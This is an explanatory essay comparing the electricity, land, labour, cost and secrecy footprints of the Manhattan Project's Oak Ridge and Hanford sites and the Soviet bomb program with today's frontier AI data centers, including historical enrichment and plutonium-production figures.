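# The industrial footprints of the Manhattan Project, the Soviet atomic program and frontier AI

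## What it takes to make a bomb's material or a frontier AI model

The Manhattan Project was the American program that produced the first atomic bombs, during the Second World War. The Soviet Union set up its own bomb laboratory in 1943 and tested a bomb in 1949. Both countries built some of the largest factories of their time and tried to keep them secret. Companies that train the most capable AI models now build sites that draw as much electricity as a city, and people often compare this buildout to the bomb programs. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI expects hundreds of billions of dollars to be spent on these sites by the end of 2027, and compares this to the cost of the Manhattan Project. It also thinks the comparison is misleading in one respect, because the AI buildout is much harder to keep secret.

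A bomb program has to make some kilograms of a metal that hardly exists in usable form, and an AI program has to do an enormous amount of calculation to produce a file of numbers. Electricity limits both, though for different reasons.

### Why the material was the hard part

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, which splits and releases more neutrons, and those split other nuclei. Few kinds of atom can sustain this chain reaction, and the bomb programs chose two, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fissile material means either of these, pure enough for an explosive chain reaction.

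In *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, divided making a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile. It judged the first stage the most difficult. A state with too little material cannot make a weaker bomb instead, because the device would give no significant nuclear yield.

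The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on the sites that produced the bombs' material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists total spending of about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, took 63 percent of that, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Physicists in many countries already knew the basic ideas. He argues that German scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building an industry from it.

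### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 percent for a weapon. The two isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses) behave identically chemically, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1 percent.

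Gaseous diffusion, the method used in the largest early plants, does this by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and forcing it through a porous barrier. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. The lighter molecules move faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043, so one pass through a barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. A plant therefore sends the gas through a long chain of barriers, called a cascade, and passes the depleted gas back down the chain to be processed again. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, it takes some 1,400 stages to reach even the 3 to 4 percent uranium-235 that an ordinary power reactor needs.

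Every stage has its own compressor, because the gas loses pressure crossing the barrier and has to regain it before the next stage. The compressors are why the plant uses so much electricity. Electricity made up about 75 percent of production costs in the American plants of 1980, according to figures in *Separating Isotopes With Lasers*, an article from Los Alamos.

Engineers measure a plant's output in separative work units. The unit takes account of how much uranium the plant handles, how rich the product is and how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and W of waste, with uranium-235 fractions x<sub>F</sub>, x<sub>P</sub> and x<sub>W</sub>, the separative work is

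S = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

S matters to an outside observer because, in an ideal cascade, it is proportional to the total volume of gas flowing through the stages, and so to the energy needed to move it (course note *Nuclear Energy Economics and Policy Analysis*, 2004). Doubling the separative work therefore doubles the gas to compress and the electricity needed. The World Nuclear Association puts the electricity use at roughly 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work.

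A megawatt measures power, the rate at which a plant draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour measures energy, the amount it uses over a period. A generator that runs at one megawatt for one hour produces one megawatt-hour, as the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* explains. A diffusion plant that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, enough for 960 units of separative work at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit. By the formula above, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 units if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, so the plant can make about 5 kilograms a day. In five days it would have 25 kilograms, the amount of highly enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats as significant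 for a weapon.

The plant's electricity use is not enough to tell what it is making. A tonne of natural uranium can yield 120 to 130 kilograms of power reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade metal, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Electricity use also depends on the method. Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that replaced diffusion from the 1960s on, do the same separative work with about a fiftieth of the electricity. Before then, the power demand alone limited enrichment to the major industrial nations, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*.

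### Breeding plutonium

Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a bomb program has to make it. In a nuclear reactor, which runs a chain reaction at a controlled rate, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting. Each becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. By the Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb, a reactor makes about a gram of plutonium a day for every megawatt of heat it produces. A reactor running steadily at 100 megawatts of heat would therefore need about 80 days to make 8 kilograms, the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium. A reactor's heat output can be used to estimate its plutonium production, much as a diffusion plant's electricity use can be used to estimate its separative work.

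Operators making plutonium for weapons have to take the fuel out of the reactor early, because otherwise some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. Fuel removed early contains little plutonium, so it takes about 4,000 pounds of uranium to produce one pound, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*.

Workers leave the used fuel to cool and then reprocess it to extract the plutonium. In the method most plants now use, they chop up the fuel rods, dissolve them in nitric acid and draw the plutonium and uranium into an organic solvent (Schoeppner 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*). Ordinary chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, unlike two isotopes of uranium. The fuel is so radioactive that the work has to be done behind thick concrete. Dissolving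 it also releases krypton-85, an inert radioactive gas that has a half-life of 10.8 years and is hard to capture.

Enriched uranium can be used in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The design is so simple that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing it first. Plutonium costs less to produce, and a bomb needs less of it, but it requires implosion, a harder design that uses explosives to squeeze a core from all sides. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*, the Manhattan Project pursued both routes because its leaders could not be sure that either would work. The Soviet program also pursued both. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) dates the first Soviet plutonium explosion to 1949 and the first Soviet test with enriched uranium to October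 1951.

### Making a frontier AI model

A frontier AI program is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such a model is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a huge set of stored numbers called the model's weights.

Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with random ones and feeds the model text, a stretch at a time. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and a program measures the error against the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions the weights hold a great deal of what the text contained. Further rounds, which developers call post-training, fit the model to particular kinds of work. heise online reports in *AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly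 come from this later stage.

All of this takes compute, which means both the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and the chips that supply it. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, according to the same expert review that heise online covered, as summarized in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about five times as many. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, if its memory could hold the model.

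Once training ends, the developer can run the model for its users. Running it doesn't change the weights, but each answer takes new computation on the same sorts of chip, so a popular model needs a great many of them. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file takes almost no work, whereas producing a second kilogram of enriched uranium takes as much separative work as producing the first.

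Electricity limits AI because each operation on a chip uses a little of it and turns it into heat. Developers pack chips close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. One standard cabinet holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries it to large outdoor cooling machines, which release it into the air.

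AI chips are of little use without electricity, and Epoch AI regards power as the main influence on where AI data centers are built. In 2025 it projected that those in the United States would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the average demand of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about 5 percent of American generating capacity and about 90 percent of Britain's.

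A given diffusion plant gets a nearly constant amount of separative work from each megawatt-hour. The electricity used to train an AI model is a weaker guide to the model's capability, because chips, training methods and data all keep improving.

### What an outsider can see

A program's footprint is the power, land, labor and materials it must use and the waste it must produce. A signature is an observable trace of an activity. *MASINT* (2022), an introduction to measurement and signature intelligence from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that anything that vibrates, makes a sound, leaves a trace, or gets hot or cold may have a signature that an observer can use. A reactor's warm cooling water is a signature, and so is a purchase order. Grape and colleagues point out that an enrichment plant needs vacuum components and corrosion-resistant materials, and that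 buying them usually leaves a trail.

Governments respond with denial, which keeps information from an observer, and deception, which gives the observer false information. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former CIA analyst, describes how the Soviet Union used both near Moscow. It hid command posts for its wartime leaders deep underground (denial) and made the surface look like research facilities (deception). The deception worked on American analysts until the early 1980s, when an Air Force group compared ten years of overhead images and noticed inconsistencies.

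An observer may want to know whether a secret program exists, how large it is, and how far it has got. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for another. Krypton-85 in the air can show that someone is reprocessing fuel, but not whether a bomb design works. A power line can indicate a plant's size without revealing its purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment found that Iraq and South Africa hid the size and details of their nuclear programs, but not every sign that the programs existed. Progress is often the hardest to judge, because producing the material leaves many signatures and work on the weapon's other parts leaves far fewer. Similarly, Epoch AI can find data centers and estimate their power, but it often cannot tell for certain who is using the chips inside.

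The programs are about eighty years apart. The Manhattan Project started in a hurry. Work at Oak Ridge was already under way when President Roosevelt authorized the project, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 19, 1942 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, approves the purchase of land at Oak Ridge | Atomic Heritage Foundation |
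| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction | National Park Service |
| December 28, 1942 | Roosevelt authorizes the Manhattan Project | Atomic Heritage Foundation |
| February 1943 | The Soviet Union creates Laboratory No. 2 to work on a bomb | Grape and colleagues |
| 1944 | Hanford's first reactor begins making plutonium | Schoeppner |
| July 16, 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico | Brookings |
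| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Brookings |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb, made with plutonium | Grape and colleagues |
| October 18, 1951 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb made with enriched uranium | Grape and colleagues |
| 2013 | The last American diffusion plant closes | World Nuclear Association |
| 2025 | The largest AI training runs probably pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Inside Privacy |
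| Early 2026 | Epoch AI's forecast date for the first gigawatt-scale AI data center | Epoch AI |

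## Oak Ridge: the uranium plants in Tennessee

At Oak Ridge, the Army built three uranium enrichment plants, a pilot reactor for making plutonium, and a town for the people who ran them. In 1942 nobody knew which enrichment method would work at full scale, so the Army paid for several at once.

### Why the Army chose eastern Tennessee

The official history of the site by the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, lists the District's requirements. It wanted land between the Allegheny and Rocky Mountains, where enemy bombers would have trouble reaching it, with 100 to 150 megawatts of electricity and 370,000 gallons of water a minute for industrial use. Most of the water was for full-size plutonium reactors, which the Army later decided to build at Hanford instead. The District also wanted a railroad, a supply of labor, and land cheap enough to buy outright, because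 tight security required owning it. It wanted ridges between the plants for security and in case of an accident.

The Army chose about 59,000 acres along the Clinch River, 20 miles west of Knoxville. The site was a rough rectangle, 16 miles long and 7 miles wide, with the river on three sides. According to the Manhattan District, the need for electricity influenced the choice more than any other requirement. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that generates electricity in the region, already had a high-voltage line across the land. The Army had also considered sites near Chicago, which were too small, and one near Shasta Dam in California, which was closer to the coast than the Army liked. Washington State had plenty of power from its dams, but it seemed exposed to attack and the plants would have needed long transmission lines.

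About 1,000 families, most of them farmers, lived there around crossroads settlements such as Wheat, Elza, Scarboro and Robertsville. The Tennessee Encyclopedia gives their number as roughly 4,000 people. Ray Smith, a local historian, estimated 3,000 in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The Army usually negotiated with each landowner, but at Oak Ridge it was in a hurry and used condemnation, in which a federal court gives the government possession at once and settles the price later. The Manhattan District's separate volume on the land (1947) dates the court petition to October 6, 1942, and the first requests to leave to November 15. The government deposited the appraised value of each tract with the court. Owners could withdraw most of it and still contest the price, but many had trouble finding another farm or the means to move. Congressman John Jennings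 telegraphed President Roosevelt that "their plight is desperate" (Appalachian History, *Wheat, TN disappears at the hands of the Manhattan Project*, 2019).

The land purchases were public. Local newspapers printed the amounts deposited, and owners organized against the purchases. In May 1943 a jury awarded $22,000 for land that the War Department had appraised at $15,000. That August a subcommittee of the House of Representatives began investigating the purchases. Within a year of the Army choosing the site, anyone following the federal court, the press and Congress could have learned where it was and roughly how big, but not that it was connected to uranium. The Army had first designated the land as a demolition range, and the Manhattan District complained that the secrecy around the construction was producing rumors.

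### The four plants

Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, separated uranium-235 from uranium-238 with machines called calutrons. These gave uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerated them, and sent them through a magnetic field that bent their paths into circles. If the atoms have the same charge and energy, the radius of the circle is proportional to the square root of the mass, so the circle for uranium-238 is √(238/235), or about 1.0064, times as wide as the circle for uranium-235. On a path with a radius of one meter, the two streams are about 13 millimeters apart after half a turn, and a pocket placed in the path of the lighter one can collect it.

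A calutron separates the isotopes much more cleanly than one diffusion barrier does, but each beam carries very little uranium. Early plans called for 2,000 beam sources to collect 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, or a twentieth of a gram per source, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The calutron tanks stood between magnets in large loops called racetracks. A racetrack of 96 tanks was 122 feet long. The magnets needed a great deal of wire and copper was short, so the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the coils.

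Y-12 was built without a pilot plant to test the design, and the first racetrack failed in late 1943. The magnets pulled the tanks out of line, and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. General Groves shut the racetrack down in December. By then he had agreed to double the size of Y-12, partly because Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, had warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected. More than 15,000 people were building the plant in 1943, and the operator hired and trained another 5,000 to run and maintain it.

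K-25 used gaseous diffusion, with about 3,000 stages of barriers and compressors arranged in a cascade. Its four-story, U-shaped building was half a mile long and 1,000 feet wide and covered 44 acres, more than any other roofed building of the time. The plant was a third complete before anyone had found a barrier material that worked. It cost $512 million, over a quarter of the project's spending through 1945, and 9,000 people in three shifts monitored it. It had its own 238-megawatt steam power station because the process needed electricity at frequencies that the grid did not supply.

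By the spring of 1944 Y-12 was behind schedule and K-25 still lacked a good barrier. Oppenheimer suggested a third method, thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy. Each unit was a column in which liquid uranium hexafluoride filled a gap of a hundredth of an inch between a hot surface and a cold one. Molecules containing uranium-235 tend to gather near the hot surface, where the liquid rises, so the top of the column becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The resulting plant, S-50, had 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high. Its building was 522 feet long, according to the Department of Energy (2013). Twenty-one companies turned the job down, and the one that took it finished in 69 days.

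S-50 ran on steam from K-25's power station. It used little electricity, but it took steam that would otherwise have generated electricity, so TVA had to build another line to make up the loss. An observer who looked only at S-50's electricity supply would have badly underestimated its energy use.

The three plants eventually worked in series. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 to between 1 and 2 percent, K-25 raised it to about 20 percent, and Y-12 completed the enrichment. They produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

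The fourth plant, X-10, made plutonium as a trial run for Hanford. It was an air-cooled reactor inside a concrete shell seven feet thick, with a small chemical plant next to it for extracting the plutonium. It started up on November 4, 1943. Los Alamos had its first plutonium samples the following spring, and studies of them that summer heavily influenced the design of the bomb.

### How much electricity the site used

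In 1942, planners expected the electromagnetic process to need 30 megawatts. By 1945 the Manhattan District was planning for a total of 310 megawatts, with 200 at Y-12, 80 at K-25, 23 in the town, 6 at S-50 and 1 at X-10. Actual use peaked in August 1945, the month the war ended.

The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, used the records to work out what this came to. The whole site consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours that August. The month had 31 days, or 744 hours, so the average power was

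200,000,000 kWh ÷ 744 h ≈ 269,000 kW, or 269 megawatts,

roughly a quarter of what a gigawatt AI data center would draw. National generation between 1943 and 1945 averaged 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 22.7 billion a month. Oak Ridge's share was therefore

200 million kWh ÷ 22,700 million kWh ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.9 percent.

The official history gives two figures for electricity use in August. Its summary gives 300 million kilowatt-hours, while its chapter on the electrical system gives 200 million and a maximum load of 298 megawatts. The larger figure must be an error, because it would mean an average load of 403 megawatts, which is higher than the maximum. With 200 million, the average load was 90 percent of the maximum, which fits plants that ran day and night.

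Many accounts give a far larger share. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who commanded Oak Ridge under Groves, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that the site at full operation used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. An Energy Department booklet, *The Manhattan Project*, repeats the claim. One-seventh of a month's national generation would have been about 3.2 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of nearly 4,400 megawatts. TVA could not have supplied that much even with no other customers, because its entire generating capacity in August 1945 was 2,507 megawatts.

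Reed suspects that Nichols meant one-seventh of TVA's power, not the country's. The site's lines could deliver 310 megawatts, a little over 12 percent of TVA's capacity. That is closer to one-eighth, but the explanation is plausible because no other total in the records comes anywhere near the claim.

A change of 0.9 percent in national electricity use would have been easy to miss during the war, when factories everywhere were expanding. Oak Ridge was more visible in TVA's own accounts, where it was the second-largest customer. Even there, a big new load could have been explained by aluminum production for aircraft, which also took enormous amounts of power. TVA lists aluminum and the secret project on the Clinch River as its two critically important wartime customers.

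Most of the electricity went into Y-12's magnets and beams. From November 1943 to July 1945, the plant used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, about 100 times the energy the Hiroshima bomb released.

### Counting the people and the money

The Army also kept underestimating how big the town would need to be. It first planned for about 5,000 people, then raised the figure to 13,000, then 42,000, then 66,000. By the summer of 1945 about 75,000 people lived on the site, some 61,000 of them in the town and 14,000 in Happy Valley, a construction camp beside K-25. That made Oak Ridge the fifth-largest city in Tennessee less than three years after the Army chose the farmland it was built on.

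More people worked at Oak Ridge than lived there, even though the residents included children and other family members. Employment peaked at 82,000 in May 1945. Workers who lived elsewhere commuted in almost 25,000 vehicles a day at one point and on about 50 contract bus routes, some of them 90 miles long.

Figures for the whole project vary much more, mainly because they count different things. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) uses the Army's postwar personnel report. Its monthly count of contractors' employees peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, while its chart of everyone the contractors hired up to the end of 1946 shows about 610,000, by his reading. The usual total of 125,000 to 130,000 therefore includes only the people working at one time.

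| Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75,000 | Residents of the Oak Ridge site, summer 1945 | Manhattan District |
| 82,000 | People employed at Oak Ridge, May 1945 | Manhattan District |
| 125,310 | Contractors' employees on the whole project at the peak, June 1944 | Wellerstein |
| About 485,000 | Estimated hires on the whole project up to August 1945 | Wellerstein |
| About 610,000 | Hires on the whole project up to the end of 1946 | Wellerstein |

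Turnover explains the gap between the peak and the total. Construction crews lost an average of 17 percent of their workers a month at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Hanford. Among the workers who operated the Oak Ridge plants, turnover was 6.6 percent a month. Some workers left because of illness, another job or the living conditions, and contractors fired others, often for not turning up.

Wellerstein had no exact figure for hires up to the end of the war, so he estimated it. He assumed that each month the project hired enough people to cover the growth in its workforce and to replace about 17 percent of its workers. At the peak, it would have had to hire more than 21,000 people a month just to replace those who left. Applying this assumption to the monthly workforce counts up to the end of 1946 gives roughly the recorded 610,000 hires. He then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945,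 which left about 485,000.

The estimate is rough because turnover varied. Among construction workers at Oak Ridge, it reached about 42 percent in November 1945, after the war. If the wartime rate was below the average, 485,000 is too high. Both totals count hires, so a person who left and came back may appear twice. Still, roughly half a million people worked on the project during the war, about one American in 250.

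The cost figures differ mostly because they have different end dates. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris reproduces monthly spending from *The New World*, Hewlett and Anderson's history of the project. The monthly figures add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, $1.91 billion by the end of that year and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Either of the later totals rounds to the familiar "$2 billion". Brookings' figure for the end of 1945 is almost the same, at $1.89 billion. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, shortly after employment had peaked.

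Most of the project's spending at Oak Ridge went into the plants. The town's houses, schools, roads, water supply and other shared services cost about $107 million to build, less than a tenth of the site's total.

### Hiding the purpose of a site this large

The Army could not hide a city of 75,000 people, so it concentrated on hiding the city's purpose. The names helped a little. The Clinton Engineer Works took its name from the nearest town of any size, which gave no hint of what the plants made. The Army customarily named engineer districts after their location, and the Manhattan District had its first headquarters in New York. It kept the name after the headquarters moved to Tennessee, so the name then suggested the wrong location.

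The Army also withheld its estimates of workers and residents from officials in the surrounding towns, even though it needed their help with roads, schools and housing. Guards controlled the gates. Department of Energy photographs show billboards inside reminding people to keep quiet about their work.

The most important protection for Oak Ridge's secrecy was how little each worker knew. According to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*, very few knew what they were working on. This was practical because an operator could run a calutron from a control panel without knowing what it was collecting, and because the four plants stood in valleys away from the town. It also made turnover less dangerous, since few of the thousands of people who left every month knew enough to reveal the plants' purpose.

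Secrecy also affected labor relations. Federal law gave workers a process for choosing a union, but it involved public hearings and investigations that could reveal classified information. The Manhattan District's history of personnel describes how the District persuaded unions to withdraw some petitions and got the labor board to suspend action on others. Officials also attended union meetings at Oak Ridge and reviewed the unions' correspondence.

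Oak Ridge was so muddy during construction that people in Knoxville could recognize its residents by their shoes. Some local people resented how much cash and how many ration stamps the residents brought to the shops. The neighbors knew that something very large was going on behind the ridges. Officials kept its purpose secret from them and from the workers, but George Koval, a Soviet agent serving in the US Army, had access to the site.

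## Hanford: the plutonium plants and wartime censorship

Hanford, in the dry southeast of Washington State, produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The Army could not build a full-size plutonium plant at Oak Ridge because the uranium plants there were going to use all of the Tennessee Valley Authority's spare electricity. It also wanted much more empty land around the reactors than was available in eastern Tennessee.

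### Choosing and clearing the land

On December 14, 1942, project officials and scientists met in Wilmington, Delaware, with engineers from du Pont, the chemical company that would build and run the plant. According to the Manhattan District's design history (1946), they asked for the factories to stand in an area of 12 by 16 miles, with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles and no main railroad or highway within 10. Only employees could enter a six-mile strip around that area, and nobody could live within a rectangle of about 44 by 48 miles. The plant would also need at least 25,000 gallons of water a minute and 100 megawatts of electricity.

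The planners chose these distances because they feared a reactor might explode or a plant might release intensely radioactive gas. Spreading the factories out also meant an accident at one need not stop the others.

The need for electricity led the search to the Pacific Northwest. War industries were causing power shortages in many parts of the country, but the new Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams on the Columbia River still had capacity to spare. Three men spent the second half of December inspecting sites in Washington, Oregon and California, and General Groves approved Hanford in January.

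Sources give different sizes for Hanford because they count different things. The Manhattan District controlled about 428,000 acres, or 670 square miles. It planned to buy 127,000 acres, mostly in the center, lease 189,000 acres in a ring around them, and restrict the use of 41,000 acres on the approaches. The government already owned the other 71,000. A court order that gave the Army immediate possession covered only 193,833 acres, or 303 square miles, according to a document at the National Security Archive, a private collection of declassified records. The site today covers 586 square miles.

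About 1,500 people lived on the Hanford site, in three small towns and on scattered farms and ranches. Almost nine-tenths of the land was grazing land, so poor that five sheep needed 120 acres. Some landowners had only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, and the Army barred Native American tribes, including the Wanapum, from land they had always used.

As at Oak Ridge, landowners fought the Army in open court. Officials could not explain why they needed the land, and a rumor spread that the government was seizing it for du Pont's private profit. The Manhattan District later listed this rumor among the reasons it had trouble agreeing on prices.

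### Why a plutonium plant needs water more than electricity

A reactor, unlike an enrichment plant, gets its energy from fission, so its operators' main problem is removing heat.

Each Hanford reactor was a block of graphite with 2,004 aluminum tubes running through it. Operators loaded the tubes with about 70,000 short cylinders of uranium, sealed in aluminum, and pumped river water through the narrow gap between the cylinders and the tube walls. Du Pont designed each reactor to run at 250 megawatts of heat. According to the operating history by the Manhattan District (1946), cooling one took 30,000 gallons of water a minute, or about 1,890 kilograms a second. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,190 joules. If the water carried away all the heat, it therefore warmed by

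250,000,000 W ÷ (1,890 kg/s × 4,190 J/kg per °C) ≈ 32 °C.

The operators kept the water leaving the hottest tube below about 65 °C, partly because hotter water would corrode the aluminum. Cooling therefore limited how much plutonium a reactor could make. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, the physicist Henry Smyth withheld the planned output for security reasons but wrote that making one gram of plutonium a day releases 500 to 1,500 kilowatts of heat. Anyone who learned how much water the reactors used and how much it warmed could have used this figure to estimate the output. At one gram a day per megawatt, three reactors at their full rating would make about 750 grams a day.

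Together the reactors needed 90,000 gallons of cooling water a minute, more than a city of a million people would normally use. The Columbia's average flow was about 600 times that. If the reactors' heat had mixed evenly through the river, it would have warmed the water by only about a twentieth of a degree Celsius, so an observer would have had to measure close to the outlets to detect the warming.

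The water also had to keep flowing after a shutdown. Control rods could stop the chain reaction in about two and a half seconds, but the radioactive fission products kept producing heat. The operators feared that without water a steam explosion might scatter radioactive uranium over a wide area. They had steam-driven pumps in case the electricity failed, and emergency tanks in case both kinds of pump failed.

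Most of the reactors' electricity went to pumping water. Running all the equipment in the three reactor areas at once would have drawn about 85 megawatts, including more than 60 for the pumps. Hanford's reactors needed less than a third as much electricity as Oak Ridge, but the site covered seven times as much land.

The power request was still large enough to attract attention. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, the Defense Plant Corporation asked the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold electricity from the federal dams, in January 1943 to supply a "mystery load" at Hanford. The corporation was a federal agency that was setting up metal and chemical plants in the region, so its request would have looked less strange than one from a bomb project.

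### The plants and the people who built them

The first reactor, B, started up on September 26, 1944. The next two, D and F, stood about six miles apart along the river. Uranium from the reactors spent weeks under water while its most intense radioactivity faded. Shielded railroad cars then took it to the separation plants, concrete buildings about 800 feet long with walls seven feet thick around the equipment. Operators ran the equipment by remote control, watching through periscopes. According to the Department of Energy, the first plant was designed to process one ton of irradiated uranium a day, which would yield about 250 grams of plutonium.

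The radioactive gases went up a 200-foot stack, and weather forecasters at the site helped the operators choose times when the wind would dilute them. In 1949, Hanford released such gases deliberately. During the war, anyone downwind with the right instruments could have detected the gases, but the Army was more immediately concerned about how many people had to know that the site existed.

The construction camp held 50,000 people at its peak. To fill it, recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, according to the Manhattan District's construction history (1946). They looked as far as Alaska and Canada. Nearly 168,000 people therefore heard about a huge construction job without working on it. Richland, the town for the plant's permanent staff, grew from 250 people to 15,000 by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *History & Culture*. Du Pont placed about 47,000 purchase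 orders during construction.

### How the Army kept the project quiet

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Army security officers thought total secrecy was unlikely in such a large program and concentrated on protecting its scientific ideas, industrial methods and military purpose.

The main tool for secrecy was compartmentalization, giving each person only the information the job required. The Army applied this rule to paperwork and suppliers as well as plant operators. It divided blueprints so that no one person could see the overall design. Equipment orders barred companies from making and assembling an item in the same place. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily work out what the materials were for. Hanford's builders also split orders to get equipment faster, so the practice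 did not always slow the work.

Compartmentalization was much less popular among scientists. A June 1943 agreement between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos named the people who could exchange information and ruled out subjects such as production reactors and schedules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because of the secrecy. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because people who each held half of an idea could not put the halves together. Nobody can test that estimate, and Groves believed that compartmentalization instead made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs.

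The Army withheld information more often than it lied. It gave workers at the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee a plausible but false account of the process and the product, but at Hanford it mostly refused to explain either. The area engineer, Colonel Franklin Matthias, and his staff had to speak at local service clubs to counter the rumors about du Pont.

Newspapers were a harder problem because the government did not control them. The wartime Office of Censorship relied on editors and broadcasters to follow a voluntary code. Groves at first doubted that the atomic project should come under the code, but agreed after an official at the Office insisted that nothing else would work. On June 28, 1943, the Office's director, Byron Price, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium or a list of related subjects. Newsrooms across the country learned from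 the request that the government considered atomic energy sensitive.

Officials allowed some local news about Oak Ridge and Hanford because they thought complete silence would attract more attention. The region's papers could report court cases over Hanford land if they did not give the site's purpose or link it to other sites. Matthias promised local editors the full story when it broke, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Los Alamos was smaller and more isolated, so the Army tried to keep it out of the press altogether and censored its residents' mail. Security staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for leaks. They also checked less obvious sources, such as the statements contractors filed when they sold stock.

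Congress had to approve the project's funding. At first the Army used its ordinary engineering budget, but it needed at least $600 million for the fiscal year that began in July 1944. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders, and in June four senators heard the same account. These seven helped pass the funding without telling most other members what it was for.

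Albert Engel, a congressman on the committee that approved spending, was less willing to take the Army's word. The War Department had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943. In February 1945 he went back to the department with rumors of waste and demanded to see the plants. Stimson persuaded him not to object on the House floor. In May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge.

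### What got out

Information leaked throughout the project. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on the project's own intelligence history. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. The total is a poor measure of damage because it depends on how hard the investigators looked. In one case, they traced sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

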